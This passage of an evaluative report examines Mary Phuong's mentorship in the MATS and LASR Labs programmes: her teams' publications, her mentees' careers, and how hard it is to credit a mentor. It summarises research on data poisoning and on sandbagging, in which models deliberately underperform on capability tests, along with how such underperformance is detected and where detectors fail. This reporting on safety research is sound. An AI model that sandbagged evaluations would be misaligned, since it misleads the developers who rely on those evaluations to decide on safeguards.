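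The team released the paper in February 2026 as a preprint that lists no conference or journal. On 15 February, all four authors published a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, about possible explanations and open questions.

### A MATS project on models that underperform on purpose

MATS placed fellows with Phuong at least once. Its list of projects from summer 2025 names her as the mentor of Arnav and Yulong Lin (MATS, 2025). Arnav had just been on her first LASR team. The MATS cohort held its closing symposium on 22 August, nearly four weeks into LASR's summer round, so Phuong was probably supervising two groups at once for most of August.

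The fellows studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. A developer who relied on the test could release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues proposed asking the same question in several wordings and measuring how much the answers vary. A model that lacks an ability should fail in much the same way each time, but a sandbagging model has to choose how to fail, so its answers may vary more. In the version they tested, they converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then averaged the distances between them. The method needs no access to the model's internals and no training examples of sandbagging.

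*Same Question, Different Lies* was a poster at ICML 2026, another leading machine learning conference. Its authors are Lin, Bernabeu-Perez, Arnav, Lennie Wells and Phuong. The paper is also in the ICLR 2026 programme, probably at a workshop, since ICML doesn't normally take papers that another major conference has already published in full.

The authors have described their success in different ways. In August 2025, Arnav and Lin wrote that inconsistency distinguished sandbagging from real inability "in some cases". In the plain-language summary for ICML, they say that the method "reliably detected fake incompetence". *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a companion paper by the same five authors that is also on the ICLR 2026 programme, reports that the method caught 67% of sandbagging with a false-positive rate of 5%. The authors call the problem open. "Reliably" seems generous for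 a method that missed a third of cases, unless the later version did much better.

The companion paper's main result is a warning about a rival approach, which trains a detector on examples of deceptive and honest text. The detector caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model, because it had learned to tell the models apart rather than to recognise deception.

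### How much the publications show

Three of the four projects, including Li's, reached NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. That is a good record for people new to the field, since the reviewers had no stake in the programmes. MATS also invited Arnav and Lin, the team behind the consistency project, to give a spotlight talk. It chose ten teams from a cohort of 98 fellows, based on their mid-programme research plans.

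It is harder to judge how unusual this is among mentors. MATS's *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026) analyses an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. About 40% of the 73 respondents whose latest cohort came before summer 2025 reported a paper at a top conference. Phuong's record looks better, but the two are hard to compare because the survey counted people and her record counts projects. Failed projects may also leave no public record, so three out of four may overstate her success rate.

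There is less evidence that other researchers have used the work. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) cites the consistency paper, which at least shows that others working on sandbagging know of it. Li and Tan took part in the SPAR follow-up to Li's paper, so it doesn't count as independent use.

Phuong's contribution may be clearest in the choice of questions. Three of the eight ideas in MATS's description of her stream closely match the two LASR papers and the consistency paper. But she wrote the list after some of the ideas had become papers, so it could include ideas that the teams proposed or substantially changed.

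### What the mentees did next

Ten people appear to have done research under Phuong on these four projects. Wells may be an eleventh, but MATS names only Arnav and Lin as fellows on the consistency paper. At least four of the ten have gone on to further AI safety work.

Arnav went from Phuong's LASR team to her MATS stream, and Bernabeu-Perez joined the same project as a co-author. This is probably the best evidence that mentees valued working with her, because Arnav already knew how she supervised and could have applied to other mentors. Streams still reviewed their own applicants in 2025, so Phuong presumably chose Arnav too. Continuing with a supervisor is also fairly common among LASR Labs alumni, many of whom have done so, according to the programme.

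Li moved towards mentoring by helping with the SPAR follow-up, in which Tan took part but Phuong didn't. If Li learned to mentor from an adviser or got the opportunity through one, that adviser is at least as likely to have been Tan as Phuong.

Draganov is now on LASR's list of supervisors from its current and previous cohorts, and he was probably a participant before that. *Phantom Transfer* has three equal authors, who would make up a normal LASR team, and its first version gave all three the same affiliation. The current version lists Draganov under Arcadia Impact, the organisation that runs LASR Labs. He may have been on the staff all along, but he probably joined after the round and then began supervising. The programme that trained him also offered him the supervising role, and it had plenty of chances to judge his work without Phuong's recommendation.

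The papers give little information about where the other six work now. Dur and Bhongade, for instance, list their affiliation as LASR Labs, where they did the research.

None of the ten seems to have published an account of being mentored by Phuong. The 13 testimonials on MATS's website, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, don't mention her, but many of them come from people who took part before she is known to have mentored there. In one, Dan Valentine, now at Anthropic, writes that Ethan Perez spent a lot of time discussing the research, got the team access to models and computing, and introduced the team to people who became collaborators. MATS chose the testimonials for its own website, so they are bound to be favourable, but similar details about Phuong would at least show what she did as a mentor.

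### What happens to alumni in general

Both programmes publish figures on how many alumni stay in AI safety. LASR Labs gives its figure in a call for applications, and MATS gives one on its website. MATS staff also surveyed alumni for MATS's *Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024). The most independent count is by Christopher Clay, who went through LinkedIn profiles for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*

| Source | Share in AI safety | People covered | Method |
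|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% have "gone on to work" in AI safety or security | Alumni of previous cohorts | Not published |
| MATS, website in 2026 | 75% work in the field now | Alumni, from 631 participants since late 2021 | Not published |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | 72 alumni of the first four programmes | Alumni described their own work |
| Clay | About 80% | 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS but not LASR Labs | AI tools and Clay's own judgement |

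The figures are similar but measure different things. As worded, LASR's figure would include someone who took a job in AI safety and has since left. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing independent alignment research, which may or may not have been paid. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and calls the result directional.

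In the call for its ninth cohort, MATS put its share at 80%, but it counted only alumni who had finished before 2025. The lower figure now on its website includes people who have had less time to find a job, so results haven't necessarily got worse.

Missing answers could also change the result a great deal. The 72 respondents to the 2024 survey were 46% of the alumni from those programmes, so about 85 people didn't reply. About 56 of the respondents were working on alignment. If none of the non-respondents were, the true share of alumni working on alignment would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. The figure is probably somewhere in between, but people whose careers have gone well have more reason to answer, so the survey may overstate it.

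The figures also don't show how many people would have entered the field anyway. On publications, 78% of respondents to the 2024 survey said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. Combining the two answers makes the result hard to interpret, and people can only guess what they would otherwise have done.

### Separating the mentor from everything else

It is hard to know how much credit a mentor deserves for mentees' later success, first because the mentees are carefully selected. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, and about 120 received offers. Someone who gets an offer and also meets Phuong's own criteria would have a good chance of a research career without her.

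Mentors also share the credit with other people. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, but 82% said the same of their peers. Arnav and Bernabeu-Perez may have gained as much from meeting each other at LASR Labs as from their supervisor.

The same survey found that the less useful mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. The most useful had more of both, and included several safety researchers at the companies building the most advanced models. Phuong's weekly meeting and hands-off style might mean she gives less time than the most useful mentors, but her job at DeepMind is similar to those of some of the best-rated ones. The survey covered programmes that ended in 2023, so it gives no direct evidence about her.

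A mentor can also help somebody's career without teaching them much. In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. According to the analysis, connections and credentials matter more than skills, although skills come first in its own count. References also seem to help with admissions. MATS (2026) found in an overview of its selection process that references from AI safety organisations were the kind most strongly associated with being selected. A reference from Phuong could therefore help a mentee get their next place, regardless of how much they had learned from her.

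The best way to estimate a programme's effect would be to compare people who just got in with people who just missed out. For MATS, the comparison group could come from the roughly 63 applicants on its waiting list for summer 2026. Its selection is also noisy, so people just above and just below the cutoff are likely to be similar. In three earlier cohorts, applications explained only 8 to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards.

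This comparison would measure the effect of MATS, not of Phuong. To measure hers, a programme would have to compare her mentees with similar people under other mentors. Participants in both programmes have some say in whose project they join, so the groups would differ from the start. Random assignment would fix that but would also give some people a mentor whose work doesn't interest them.

Phuong's ten known mentees are in any case too few to show whether her mentoring affects who stays in AI safety. If 80% of alumni stayed in the field whoever mentored them, there would be about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that all ten would stay. Even a perfect record would therefore be only weak evidence of her effect.
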